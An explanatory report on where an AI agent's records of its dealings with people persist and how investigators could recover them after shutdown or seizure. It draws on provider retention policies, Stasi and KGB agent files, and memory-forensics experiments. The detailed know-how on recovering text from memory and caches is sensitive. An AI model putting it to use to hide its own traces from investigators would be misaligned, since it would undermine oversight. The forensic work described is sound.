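# Where a language-model agent's knowledge of past interactions persists

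## Five places an agent can keep information, and what shutdown and seizure mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents search the web, edit files, send messages and make payments, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt during multi-step tasks and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight".

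An agent that deals with people accumulates information about them, which can persist in five places: the context window (the text the model can read while it produces its next output), memory stores, retrieval databases, logs, and the model's weights. Intelligence services keep a file on each source (a person they recruit to act or report for them) with the source's identity, tasks, payments and contact arrangements. An agent that recruits someone needs much the same information but has no dedicated file for it, so whatever an investigator finds later will be scattered through software that engineers designed for other purposes.

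### Why a model keeps nothing between calls

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. A token is a word or part of a word, represented as a whole number. The computation uses the tokens and the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The model adds one token and runs again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer is complete and the call ends. The call doesn't change the weights, so the next call, even from the same person a second later, starts from the same weights and whatever text arrives with it. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, call models "natively stateless" for this reason.

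Continuity comes from the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. *SIA* (2026) counts every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output as scaffold, including the standing instructions at the start of each call and the code that runs the model's tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. If the user replies after the loop ends, the next prompt includes all the earlier messages and tool calls.

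According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its interface is also stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with each request. The developer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. A saved request is therefore good evidence of what the model read, but weaker evidence of what it wrote earlier.

Each request resends the conversation so far. If each pass through the loop adds 500 tokens, the hundredth request carries 50,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry about 2.5 million. By then, a message that arrived on the tenth pass has been sent to the model 91 times. One late request can therefore contain nearly the whole session. Some interfaces avoid the resending by storing the conversation on the provider's server, though the model itself still doesn't store it. OpenAI has an optional setting for this,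 which Codex does not use, and Anthropic is testing one that deletes the text within an hour of its last use.

### A courier

In a hypothetical case, an agent needs an envelope moved across a city. It searches a public channel where people offer delivery work, picks someone who posts as kestrel_88, and opens a chat on a messaging service. It tells the courier to collect the envelope from a station locker and take it to an office, pays 120 euros, and arranges to make contact again on Thursday at six. The courier gives a real name, Marta Lind, because the payment requires one. The delivery need not be criminal, and an honest one would leave the same records.

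The six facts that matter here are the account handle, the real name, how the agent found the courier, the task, the payment and the next contact. An intelligence officer would want all of them in a source's file.

### Who writes to each place, and when

The scaffold writes the context window afresh before every call. The window holds text, or images turned into tokens, including instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and notes from earlier sessions. While the model reads it, the machine stores numbers computed from it in working memory, in a KV cache, to avoid computing them again. The window has a maximum size. When a Codex session nears the limit, as Bolin describes, the software compacts the conversation by replacing the list of messages with a shorter one. Compaction can lose details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent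 that has 50 interactions a day and keeps rolling summaries for a week. By then the 350 exchanges have been compressed at least three times, and a rare instruction from the first day may well be gone. Similarly, a summary could record that the agent paid a courier but omit the courier's handle.

A memory store is a set of files or database entries that the agent writes in order to read them in later sessions. A typical entry might record that kestrel_88 is reliable and expects a message on Thursday at six. Who decides what goes in varies a good deal. Du distinguishes fixed rules (summarise every so many turns), models that choose for themselves by calling a memory tool, and models that developers have trained to manage memory. In every case the entry is a selection. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the process as a short series of operations on a memory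 state $M_t$:

- formation, $M^{form}_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t)$, which turns the products of the current step, $\phi_t$, into candidate memories
- evolution, $M_{t+1} = E(M^{form}_{t+1})$, which merges entries, settles conflicts between them and throws some away
- retrieval, $m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)$, which picks out what bears on the present observation $o_t$ and task $Q$

The agent then acts based on the observation, the retrieved memory and the task. Evolution is the main concern for someone reading the store afterwards, because it can remove older information. For example, if the courier changes handles, the updated store may hold only the new one.

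Retrieval databases are searchable collections of text passages. The software usually stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and answers a query by returning the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The operator may load documents in bulk, or the scaffold may index conversations as they happen. Du notes that agents' databases tend to fill with tool-call logs, user corrections and partial plans. Many memory stores are also searchable by embedding, so the two categories overlap. But a memory store holds what the agent wrote for its own later use, while a retrieval database can also hold documents that predate the agent, such as a company's old list of couriers.

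Logs differ from both because the model doesn't decide what they record. The most important is the session transcript, the scaffold's saved record of one run, which includes messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent that sends every turn's result to a component that saves the session, while its memory component processes only tool outcomes that look like lessons. The transcript therefore normally contains much that the memory store lacks, including the routine administrative details investigators tend to want. Operating systems, web servers and outside services also write their own logs.

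Ordinary conversation does not change the weights. To get information about Marta Lind into them, someone has to collect text that mentions her and run a training job, either on the full model or on an adapter, a small extra set of weights used alongside it. Training shifts a great many numbers slightly, and nobody can open the file and read her name. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its developer interface unless the customer opts in. Consumer products have separate terms, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers users who allow the company to improve its models with their chats. Some research designs do update some parameters during use, and *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several.

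### One message, followed through

On Wednesday the courier writes that the envelope is in hand, that the transfer should go to Marta Lind, and that Thursday at six works. The messaging service receives the message first and may store it, and then the scaffold fetches it for the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample of an agent's raw input, in which each chat line comes with the sender's user name and the time to the second. The agent therefore receives the courier's handle with every message, although the courier never types it.

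Next the scaffold combines the message with the instructions, the earlier conversation and any notes it has loaded, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns two tool requests, one to pay 120 euros and one to save a note about Thursday. The scaffold carries out both. The payment service records a transfer and returns a receipt, which the scaffold adds to the prompt. The scaffold then sends the full prompt back to the model, which drafts a reply to the courier. At the end of the turn, the scaffold saves all of this to the session transcript.

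One of the six facts never appears in this exchange. The agent found the courier in an earlier session, and the search results are in that session's records.

| Fact | Where it first appears | Where else to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Account handle | Search results, then every chat message | Transcripts, messaging service, probably the memory store |
| Real name | The courier's Wednesday message | Transcript, messaging service, payment request |
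| How the agent found the courier | Search results in an earlier session | That session's transcript; the memory store only if the agent made a note |
| Task | The agent's own outgoing message | Transcript, messaging service |
| Payment | The tool request and the receipt | Transcript, payment account |
| Next contact | The courier's message and the reply | Memory store or a scheduled job, because the agent needs it on Thursday |

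If the scaffold indexes its conversations, a retrieval database will also hold most of this information. None of it enters the model's weights unless someone trains the model on it.

### The provider's own copy

A company that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt and usually keeps a copy for a time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its main interface for agents, the Responses API, stores response data for at least 30 days by default, and conversation objects and hosted retrieval databases remain until the customer deletes them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes prompts and outputs from its developer interface within 30 days by default, but it may keep flagged ones for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven.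 Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default except for its most capable models, which is hard to reconcile with the 30-day period. Because that page refers readers to the commercial policy for standard terms, 30 days is the safer assumption. Both companies offer zero-retention arrangements to approved customers, with exceptions for legal duties and certain flagged material. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, even those customers must accept 30 days of retention to use the most capable models, and if they use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud company. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. For some organisations, it also stores transcripts of sessions that ran on employees' own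 machines, for six years by default.

### How the surveys divide memory

Surveys of agent memory divide the subject differently, mostly by how a model uses information, whereas an investigator needs to know which machine the information is on. Hu and colleagues divide memory into token-level memory (explicit text and records), latent memory (the model's internal states) and parametric memory (weights). *MemDefrag* (Yan, Mao and Guo, 2026) adopts the same division. Under this scheme, the context window, memory stores, retrieval databases and logs are all token-level memory, the weights are parametric memory, and the KV cache is latent memory. Embeddings are harder to classify because they are numbers, but an ordinary database stores them next to text.

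The surveys also disagree with each other. Liang and colleagues treat the KV cache as the mechanism behind the context window, while Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, put it in the same family as the weights. Zhoubian and colleagues leave out both the fixed weights and the stores that agents write for themselves, which together make up most of what matters here. *Learning to Remember* comes closest to counting logs as memory, with a separate family for interaction traces, failures and workflows that an agent reuses. It also compares how well each family supports oversight, and rates stores outside the model strongest for tracing where an item came from and logging deletions, and memory inside the model weakest for audit.

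*MAPLE* (2026) describes latent memory as typically lost when a session ends, which seems right for most current products. But Yan and colleagues study models that keep a permanent pool of internal states and add to it with each new piece of text. After 50 updates, a model using their method still answered 43.0% of test questions correctly, compared with about 17.5% for two earlier designs. An agent with that kind of memory could leave saved internal states behind, though an examiner would presumably need the matching model to interpret them.

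### Four kinds of shutdown

The mildest form of shutdown is the end of a session. The scaffold stops adding to the conversation and the next session opens with a fresh context window, but very little information need be lost. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Tag, an agent that works in message threads, has its channel-level sessions replaced after about an hour of quiet or a day in total, so this kind of shutdown happens many times a week. The old sessions are archived with their full transcripts.

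When the scaffold program exits or crashes, its process stops and the operating system reclaims its working memory. Experiments are needed to determine whether an examiner can still recover text from that memory. Files on disk remain, as do scheduled jobs, which may restart the agent at a set time.

A loss of power to the host erases more, because working memory loses its contents without electricity, while data on disk remains. How much is lost depends on where the model was running. If the agent called a provider over the internet, the host never held the weights or the KV cache, and the provider's machines keep running. If the operator ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the same computer, the host held everything except the outside services.

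The last kind is withdrawal of the model. Anthropic warns developers that all requests to a retired model fail. The memory store and the transcripts survive, and because they are text, another model can read them and keep the appointment with the courier. But investigators can no longer run the same model on the same prompt to see whether it behaves the same way. Open-weight models are an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall them after release.

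### Five things to seize

A running host offers the most information. Besides the disk, it has working memory, with the current context window somewhere in it, and often accounts that are still logged in. An encrypted disk may also be unlocked while the machine is on.

Examiners make an exact copy of a powered-off disk, called a disk image, and work from that. What the image contains depends on the product. Claude Science, for example, keeps the conversation history, files and memory on the user's computer, while Anthropic holds the logs of calls to the model, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*. A hosted agent may leave almost nothing on the local disk. Even a full local record can be partly unreadable. Codex, for example, carries the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, and only OpenAI's server can decrypt it. Bolin explains that for customers with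 zero retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. An investigator who obtained the encrypted reasoning from such a customer would still need the key from OpenAI.

The provider commonly keeps its records for only 30 days, so the date of a request for them matters as much as its wording. These records may also be the only surviving copy of a session that ran on a machine no one has found.

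A copy of the weights is usually the least useful thing to seize. If the operator used a public open-weight model unaltered, the seized file is identical to the one anyone can download and holds nothing about Marta Lind. The file is worth examining only if someone has fine-tuned the model on the agent's past interactions.

The last place is accounts with third parties, here the messaging service and the payment service. OpenAI tells its customers that data an agent sends to outside services falls under those services' own retention policies. Shutting down or seizing the agent does not affect these records. If the messaging service keeps message text, which not all do, the two accounts together would contain the handle, the real name, the task, the payment and the Thursday appointment. They would not show how the agent found the courier unless the agent had mentioned it in the chat.

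## What intelligence services' agent files contained, and what captured files revealed

An intelligence service that recruited someone like the courier would file everything it learned about that person under one number. The best-documented case is the Stasi, communist East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Demonstrators occupied its offices in the winter of 1989–90, and a 1991 law opened the surviving papers. Soviet KGB records are patchier. Archives in the Baltic states hold some, and one KGB archivist copied others by hand.

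### The file on one source

The Stasi normally kept a source's file in three parts. According to the BStU, the German authority that took over the papers, Part I held the material on which the recruitment was based, such as certificates and statements from neighbours or superiors, along with later reports on how the cooperation was going. Part II held the source's own reports. Part III held proof of what the Stasi had spent on the source in hotel and travel costs, fees, and refunds for purchases. Under the Stasi's filing rules, MfS (1969), officers ordering new covers for the three parts had to give the registration number, code name, file type and name of the officer running the source.

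Teaching material from the BStU reproduces pages from the file on "Shenja", a schoolgirl whose mother had left East Germany and was trying to get her children out. Part I ran to 152 sheets and Part II to 199. The Stasi filmed Part II and, as was routine, destroyed the paper. Some files also contain written tasks. In 1955 the Stasi in Halle recruited a man from Emden, in West Germany, and sent him back there to spy. The Stasi archive's online collection, the Stasi-Mediathek, describes his "Task No. 1", which contained instructions for approaching an employee of West Germany's domestic intelligence service.

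The Stasi's foreign branch, the HV A, organized its files somewhat differently. The fullest account of its filing is *Der Deutsche Bundestag 1949 bis 1989 in den Akten* (2013), a report that the archive wrote for the German parliament. The HV A's standard file had a personal part and a working part. The working part held the source's reports, officers' notes of meetings and plans for next steps. Part III was a supplement to the personal part. People who only lent a flat or a postal address got a single combined file.

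The KGB also kept a source's personal file, which covered identity, background and recruitment, separate from the working file of reports. Lithuania has published some of these reports. The Baltic Times (2017) describes them as handwritten accounts of a completed task or of information the source had volunteered. Sources signed them with an alias. Someone with only the working file could therefore learn a lot about what a source did without learning who the source was.

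Latvia's published KGB cards, by contrast, give names, birth dates, places of residence and code names, but The Moscow Times (2019) reported that they don't show what the people did. According to Belsat, the index also lists people the KGB only thought it might recruit in a war or other emergency. The index is also incomplete. The poet Janis Rokpelnis announced that he had cooperated with the KGB, then found that his name was not among those published. The director of Latvia's archives said that only a court could establish whether someone had collaborated (RFE/RL, *New Latvian Archives Show Ex-PM, Top Judge Had Ties To KGB*, 2018).

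### Three indexes and one number

The HV A spread what it knew across several indexes, three of which matter most here.

| Index | What it held | What it left out | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16, name cards | Name, address, birth date, occupation, employer, officer in charge | Why the HV A had registered the person | About 290,000 cards |
| F22, case cards | Type of case, officers in charge, usually the number of file volumes | Real names, and often the code name | About 57,000 cards |
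| SIRA, a database of incoming reports | Title, date, source's code name, subject keywords, a grade from I (very valuable) to V (worthless) | The source's real name | About 167,000 reports in the political and military section |

Every entry also carried a registration number that linked the indexes. A reader needed both the name cards and the case cards to identify a source, because the name cards didn't distinguish sources from people under surveillance and the case cards didn't identify anyone. Another section of SIRA served as an electronic version of F22 and gave code names.

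The indexes make it possible to trace an HV A report back to its source, Dirk Schneider. Schneider sat in the West German parliament, the Bundestag, for the Greens and reported to the HV A as "Ludwig". His name card carries the number XV/4646/75. The case card with that number is for a source's file and shows that officers had archived four volumes of his reports by 1985. In SIRA, the same number appears on an incoming item from "H_Ludwig". Another SIRA record shows that the HV A wrote a report from that item alone and addressed it to the East German leader Erich Honecker, the diplomat Ewald Moldt and three senior HV A officers. The report, which survives on paper, concerns the Greens' preparations for a meeting with Honecker.

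### Why a name card often did not identify the source

One registration number usually led to several name cards, because officers registered the source and also relatives, colleagues and people the source was spying on. The Deutscher Bundestag report gives the example of "Anna", a case the HV A opened in 1962 that had filled twelve volumes of reports by the mid-1980s. Twenty-nine name cards carry its number. One is for Johanna Olbrich, who worked from 1974 to 1985 as secretary to the politician Martin Bangemann under the name Sonja Lüneburg. The rest are for people around her, including Bangemann, and for the identities on her forged papers.

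The dates on the cards help identify the main person, because the HV A generally registered that person first. The earliest card in "Anna" is Olbrich's. The rule isn't perfect, since sometimes a husband and wife were both sources in one case. Some cards are stamped "HP", for "main person", but the stamp could also mark someone in whom the HV A took a special interest, according to a 2005 article by Helmut Müller-Enbergs for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

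According to the same article, the name index has about 280,000 entries, of which only about 6,000, or roughly 2%, are for West German sources. Tens of thousands are for East Germans who helped in some way. Perhaps 17,000 are false identities, and for some of these the HV A used the details of real West Germans without their knowledge. For example, it used the details of Dieter Schanz, a member of the Bundestag, for an East German source.

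Even when a source file is matched to the right person, that person may not have known they were dealing with an intelligence service. Until 1988, the HV A used its standard source file for "contact persons" too, people from whom its officers or sources drew information, normally without revealing the connection to intelligence. It also opened the first part of such a file on people it hoped to recruit, including some it never approached.

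These distinctions have mattered in German politics. In 2008 the Free Democrats' group in the Bundestag stated in a motion that the Stasi had registered 43 members of the 1969–72 parliament as sources. The archive had found far fewer, and judged that at most five had knowingly worked for the Stasi. Its later report covered all 2,190 people who sat in the Bundestag between 1949 and 1989. The HV A had registered 1,080 of them during their time in parliament, and 132 of those appear under the number of a source's file. The report calls this last figure meaningless on its own. In 52 cases the member appears there because they belonged to the circle around somebody else who was the source.

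A surviving paper file can settle the question. A case called "Brocken" has four name cards, one of them for Rolf Merker, a Free Democrat in the Bundestag. The case's file survived because a citizens' committee in Leipzig refused to hand over the local branch's papers in 1990, and it contains information missing from the cards. It shows that the source was Horst Stein, a professor in Leipzig whom the Stasi recruited in April 1978. Stein met Merker once or twice a year until 1983, and the file includes plans for the meetings and notes of what they discussed. In a plan from March 1981, the officer's stated aim was to make Merker a steadier person to draw information from.

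### Rosenholz and the SIRA tapes

The HV A destroyed nearly all of its archive in 1990, and Müller-Enbergs estimated that files survive for only one in six of more than 63,000 cases. The surviving files seldom concern important sources. They are mostly about East Germans who lent an address or a telephone, carried messages or looked for recruits, but the files often contain clues to sources in the West.

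But the HV A had microfilmed its cards, and copies of the films reached the CIA, though nobody has publicly established how. German counter-intelligence officers began transcribing the films in the United States in 1993, and one officer named the material Rosenholz ("rosewood"). German investigators used the transcripts to expose most of the network that the HV A ran in West Germany in the late 1980s. The archive received digital images of the cards between 1999 and 2003.

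The archive's staff recovered the SIRA database separately, from surviving magnetic tapes, and had made it usable by the end of 1998. BStU's *Vierter Tätigkeitsbericht des Bundesbeauftragten für die Unterlagen des Staatssicherheitsdienstes* (1999) lists what the political and military section then contained, which was about 1.24 million entries in the subject index, some 30,000 different names in the index of people mentioned, and about 4,500 registration numbers, but no source's real name. At that point researchers could list what a source had delivered over many years but could not identify the source. The BStU hoped that the microfilms in America would supply the names, and once it had the films, researchers could look up the registration numbers on the name cards.

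Rosenholz also included about 1,700 statistical sheets from 1988, almost all on West German sources and contact persons. Each sheet omits the person's name but lists their code name, registration number, year of birth, home town, occupation, employer and motive for cooperating. These details are often enough to pick out one person from several with the same registration number. For example, if three name cards share a number and the sheet describes a secretary born in 1940, only one card is likely to fit.

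The copies lack almost all surnames from "La" to "Li", and the films stop at the turn of 1987–88, so the cards of at least 6,000 people registered later are missing. The software used to remove dirt from the images and sharpen the letters sometimes changed a digit in a registration number, which can leave a card attached to the wrong case or to none. The archive could usually correct these errors because the same card had been scanned several times with different software.

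Other records filled some of the gaps. Ludwig Erhard, economics minister and later chancellor, has no name card in Rosenholz, but the number on his card in the Stasi's central index leads to an HV A case card. Joachim Lampe, a federal prosecutor, said that Rosenholz had not proved unreliable in any investigation. He added that the HV A's label "source" revealed little about a person's state of mind, which a criminal court has to consider.

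### Mitrokhin's notes

Vasili Mitrokhin worked in the archive of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate. From 1972 he oversaw the transfer of its files from central Moscow to a new headquarters on the edge of the city, so he handled a great many of them. Until he retired in 1984, he made notes on the files, smuggled the notes out and hid them at his country house. British intelligence brought him, his family and the notes to Britain in 1992.

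Mitrokhin copied what interested him: accounts of operations, code names and, where the file gave them, the real names behind them. He abridged the material and sometimes summarised it. He took no originals or photographs, so readers of his notes have to rely on his wording and his choice of what to include.

One of the people the notes identified was Melita Norwood, a former secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association, a body involved in Britain's early atomic research. Her KGB code name was "Hola". MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had suspected her in the 1960s but had no evidence it could take to court. The notes greatly strengthened the suspicion, but the government held that they could not by themselves support a prosecution in Britain. When the story became public in 1999, Norwood, then 87, admitted passing documents to the Soviet Union, but she was not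 prosecuted.

A court would have had reason to hesitate over the notes. The originals were in Moscow, so a defence lawyer could not compare the notes with them, and there was no signature or handwriting of Norwood's to examine. In the United States, the notes led investigators to Robert Lipka, a former clerk at the National Security Agency. The FBI gathered new evidence by having someone approach him posing as a Russian officer, and Lipka pleaded guilty in 1997.

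Rosenholz was also a copy, and it was damaged, but its photographs showed the whole card, and researchers could check its numbers against SIRA, which had survived separately. The West had no similar record to check Mitrokhin's notes against, so confirmation had to come from older investigations, other defectors or the suspects themselves.

### Five tests of an agent file

These cases suggest five tests for any record that might serve as an agent file. A single record rarely passes all five, so it makes sense to apply them to all the records an investigator can link together. For the HV A, those were three indexes and a few surviving folders.

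1. **Does it identify a real person?** A name alone is weak, since people share names and, as Schanz found, a service can borrow one. The F16 cards added a birth date, address and employer. Even so, the reader has to work out which of several real people was the source.

2. **Does it link that person to a code name?** More generally, it has to connect the person to whatever label the activity is filed under. In the HV A's system the registration number did this work. Without the link, the Lithuanian reports are the work of an unknown author.

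3. **Does it record tasks, reports and payments?** This is where bare indexes do worst. The Latvian cards contain none of the three. SIRA lists reports and grades them, but the published descriptions of the HV A's indexes mention no payments, which an ordinary Stasi file kept in Part III. Payments matter because they are good evidence that a relationship existed, though less good evidence that the person knew who was paying.

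4. **Can someone search it across sources?** No individual in the HV A had the whole picture. Müller-Enbergs (2021), in *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage*, describes officers who shared a room without knowing each other's cases, and sections that each ran a source in the same institution without either head knowing. Markus Wolf, the HV A's longtime chief, worked from digests and did not study the case files. SIRA could answer questions that none of these people could. When the archive searched its political and military section for the Bundestag, it got 5,599 reports, which it could then sort by source.

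5. **Can someone read it without its keeper's help?** A microfilmed card needs a lens and some German. SIRA needed new software, and also its own thesaurus, a separate section that expands the database's abbreviations. The abbreviations could mislead even a careful reader. On a case card "IMA" means a type of file, while on a statistical sheet it means a source for special tasks. The HV A's filing rules have survived, and without them a researcher would probably have had to ask a former officer.

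## Working memory: what experiments recover after an agent stops

While an agent runs, its scaffold holds the context window as text in the computer's main memory, and the server that runs the model holds a KV cache computed from that text, usually in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). If the agent calls a model over the internet, only the text is on the agent's own computer.

### The size of a KV cache

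A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To work out the next token, the layer compares the current position with the keys of all the earlier tokens and mixes their values according to how well they match. The earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the server keeps them. Layers usually have several sets of keys and values, known as key-value heads. The cache for $s$ tokens takes up

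$$B = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times s$$

bytes, where 2 counts the key and the value, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each, $d$ the length of each key or value (the head dimension), and $b$ the bytes per number.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the size of the key-value cache for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, so a session of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes. The same session stored as plain English text, at roughly four characters a token, takes about 400 kilobytes, which makes the cache some 80,000 times larger. The courier's message on Wednesday might be 40 tokens long, which would take about 160 bytes as text and 13 megabytes in the cache.

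Other models need less memory per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives 131,072 bytes for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and only 8,064 for Kimi-Linear-48B, where 7 of the 27 layers keep a compressed entry for each token and the other 20 each keep a state of fixed size. Even 8,064 bytes is about 2,000 times the size of the token's text. *MosaicKV* (2026) notes that frontier models now accept a million tokens. At that length, a cache with Llama-3-70B's dimensions would fill more than four of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPUs.

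Engineers save the text and discard the cache partly because of the cache's size. They also do this because the server can always rebuild the cache by running the model over the text again, and because no other model can use the cache.

One exception is *KV-LTM*, which proposes keeping the cache from every session as a personal assistant's long-term memory. Its figures imply that this would take more than a terabyte of storage a year with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The pool of internal states that Yan and colleagues study is similar. In its simplest version, the model's recall of the first passage collapsed once the pool exceeded about 2,000 tokens, so such a pool could still hold a passage that the model can no longer use.

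The third exception already exists in ordinary software. The program llama.cpp, which runs open-weight models on one's own computer, can save the state of a conversation if the operator turns the option on. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested whether someone else could recover the text. They put a random marker into a conversation, saved the state, restored it from a different client's account and asked the model to continue. The restoration worked in all 200 trials, and the model reproduced the marker in 126. Gemma and Qwen each reproduced it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 and Phi-4 in 1. An examiner with a saved state and the right model might therefore recover a good deal without a transcript, but a model's failure to repeat something would not show that it was missing from the state.

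### Prompt caching

Providers benefit from keeping a KV cache after a request ends because an agent's next request repeats almost all of the last one. They can reuse the keys and values for the repeated opening, which is called prompt caching. The two requests must match continuously from the first token, and OpenAI's recent models need at least 1,024 matching tokens. Compaction rewrites the earlier conversation, so the next request can reuse the cache only up to the first changed token.

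When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it typically cleared caches after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. Its current documentation, Microsoft's *prompt caching* and DeepInfra's *prompt cache retention* now describe longer lifetimes.

| Provider | Option | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Default | At least 30 minutes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Long, at a higher price | At least 12 hours |
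| OpenAI, earlier models | In memory | Usually 5–10 minutes without use, at most an hour |
| OpenAI, earlier models | Extended, where available | Up to 24 hours |
| Microsoft Azure | In memory | Usually 5–10 minutes without use, at most an hour |
| Microsoft Azure | Extended | Up to 24 hours |
| DeepInfra | Fixed window | 5 minutes or 1 hour |

The figures for OpenAI's newer models are minimums, under an overall limit of 24 hours. Customers cannot clear the cache themselves.

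For the longer lifetimes, Microsoft moves the numbers to "GPU-local storage" when memory fills up. The reference page *kv cache* identifies OpenAI's equivalent as a solid-state drive in the same server, which would keep its contents through a power cut. OpenAI may store the numbers there in encrypted form, and it doesn't store the text with them. The drive is a poor source for an investigator, because the provider normally keeps the text itself for 30 days.

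A more useful trace is the count of tokens read from the cache, which OpenAI includes in its response to each request. If the scaffold saves that count, it is evidence that an earlier request began with the same text, even when no other record of that request survives. But it is weak evidence of a particular conversation, because many sessions may open with the same standing instructions.

### Text in a running machine

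The best measurements of text in main memory come from the same study of llama.cpp. Ibrahim and colleagues put a fresh random marker in each prompt, waited for the model to answer, copied the server program's memory and searched it for the marker. Every measured request left 13 or 14 readable copies. They then ran sessions for twelve users, one after another, and copied the memory once at the end. They found text from 11 of the twelve, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 megabytes. Because this was only one sequence of twelve, the true rate could be much lower (the 95% interval is about 65% to 98%).

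Ibrahim and colleagues used a debugger to trace where the copies came from. The server makes one when it decodes the incoming request, another when it fits the text into the model's chat format, and more as it enlarges the space that holds a growing piece of text. When it finishes with a copy, it marks the space as free but doesn't overwrite it. The researchers also tested a modified server that cleared some of these spaces. This reduced the volume of recovered text by about 69%, but they still recovered text from 11 of the 12 users, the same number as without the change.

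Moving part of the model's work to a GPU made no essential difference, because ordinary software in main memory still prepares the prompt. There were nine matches after one request to the Qwen model and sixteen after two more requests. In a separate measurement, all nine matches remained after ten seconds of idleness.

These leftovers could reveal more about an agent's session than about a chat program's. Each request contains the whole session up to that point, so one intact copy of the last prompt would include the courier's handle, real name, task, payment and next appointment. Searching for a 36-character marker shows only that the marker survived, not how many copies were intact, although the average of almost 100 kilobytes of text per copy suggests that a lot of other text usually survived with it.

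Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, captured main memory during live chats with llama.cpp and two applications built on it, Ollama and LM Studio, on Windows and Linux. The captures contained prompts and answers as readable text. Murtuza gives recovery rates for files on disk but not for memory, so the study doesn't show how reliably an examiner would find the text there. Memory matters most for llama.cpp's interactive mode, because its prompts left nothing in the disk records that Murtuza searched.

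### Text after the process stops

According to Murtuza, the text is lost once the process ends. In their last measurement, Ibrahim and colleagues shut the server down and found no markers in the memory regions they examined. This seems to support Murtuza's claim, but those regions were the ones assigned to the server's process, and that assignment disappears when the process ends. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the physical memory might still have held the text.

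An earlier experiment did find something there. Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024), in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, studied a framework in which several agents talk to one another until they finish a task. They ran it in a Windows 10 virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose whole state the host can save. Two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 over the internet, worked on three tasks in separate runs:

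- a C++ program that counts prime numbers
- an advertising email for car insurance
- examples of C++ code that might crash

After the agents exchanged three messages, the researchers force-quit the run and immediately took a snapshot of the machine while it was still switched on. They extracted all the readable text from its memory. In some cases, this included a response from the model in JSON, the structured text format that OpenAI's server uses for its answers. The recovered text differed from task to task, and the researchers don't report a recovery rate.

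The inconsistency isn't surprising, because operating systems clear a page of memory before giving it to another program, but not necessarily when the first program ends. Linux usually clears a page when it reallocates it, and Windows clears free pages in the background. Whether a given sentence survives therefore depends on what the machine has done since the program ended. The fragments may also have come from another program, such as the PowerShell window in which the agents ran.

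Without those fragments, Walker and colleagues would have had little of the conversation, because that version of AutoGen no longer kept a log. The installed files showed that someone had set it up, and the script on disk contained the user's opening request. Network captures showed connections to OpenAI's service, but encryption hid the contents. A JSON response in memory was the best available evidence linking a particular output to that machine. In the courier's case, a fragment like that might include the request to pay Marta Lind 120 euros but not mention kestrel_88, so the reader would still have to connect the name to the handle.

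All three tasks were short, and the snapshot came immediately after the agents stopped, so the study provides little evidence about what could be recovered from a machine that does other work for a day before anyone examines it.

### What graphics memory keeps

On a machine that runs its own model, the KV cache stays in the GPU's memory while the server program is using it, and often longer. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes how vLLM, a common server program, keeps the cache in one large area of GPU memory, divided into blocks that typically hold 16 tokens each. Blocks that no request is using go into a queue, and vLLM reuses the one that has been idle longest. The cache from a finished conversation can therefore stay in GPU memory until new requests need the space, but it consists only of numbers, which an examiner would need the same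 model to interpret.

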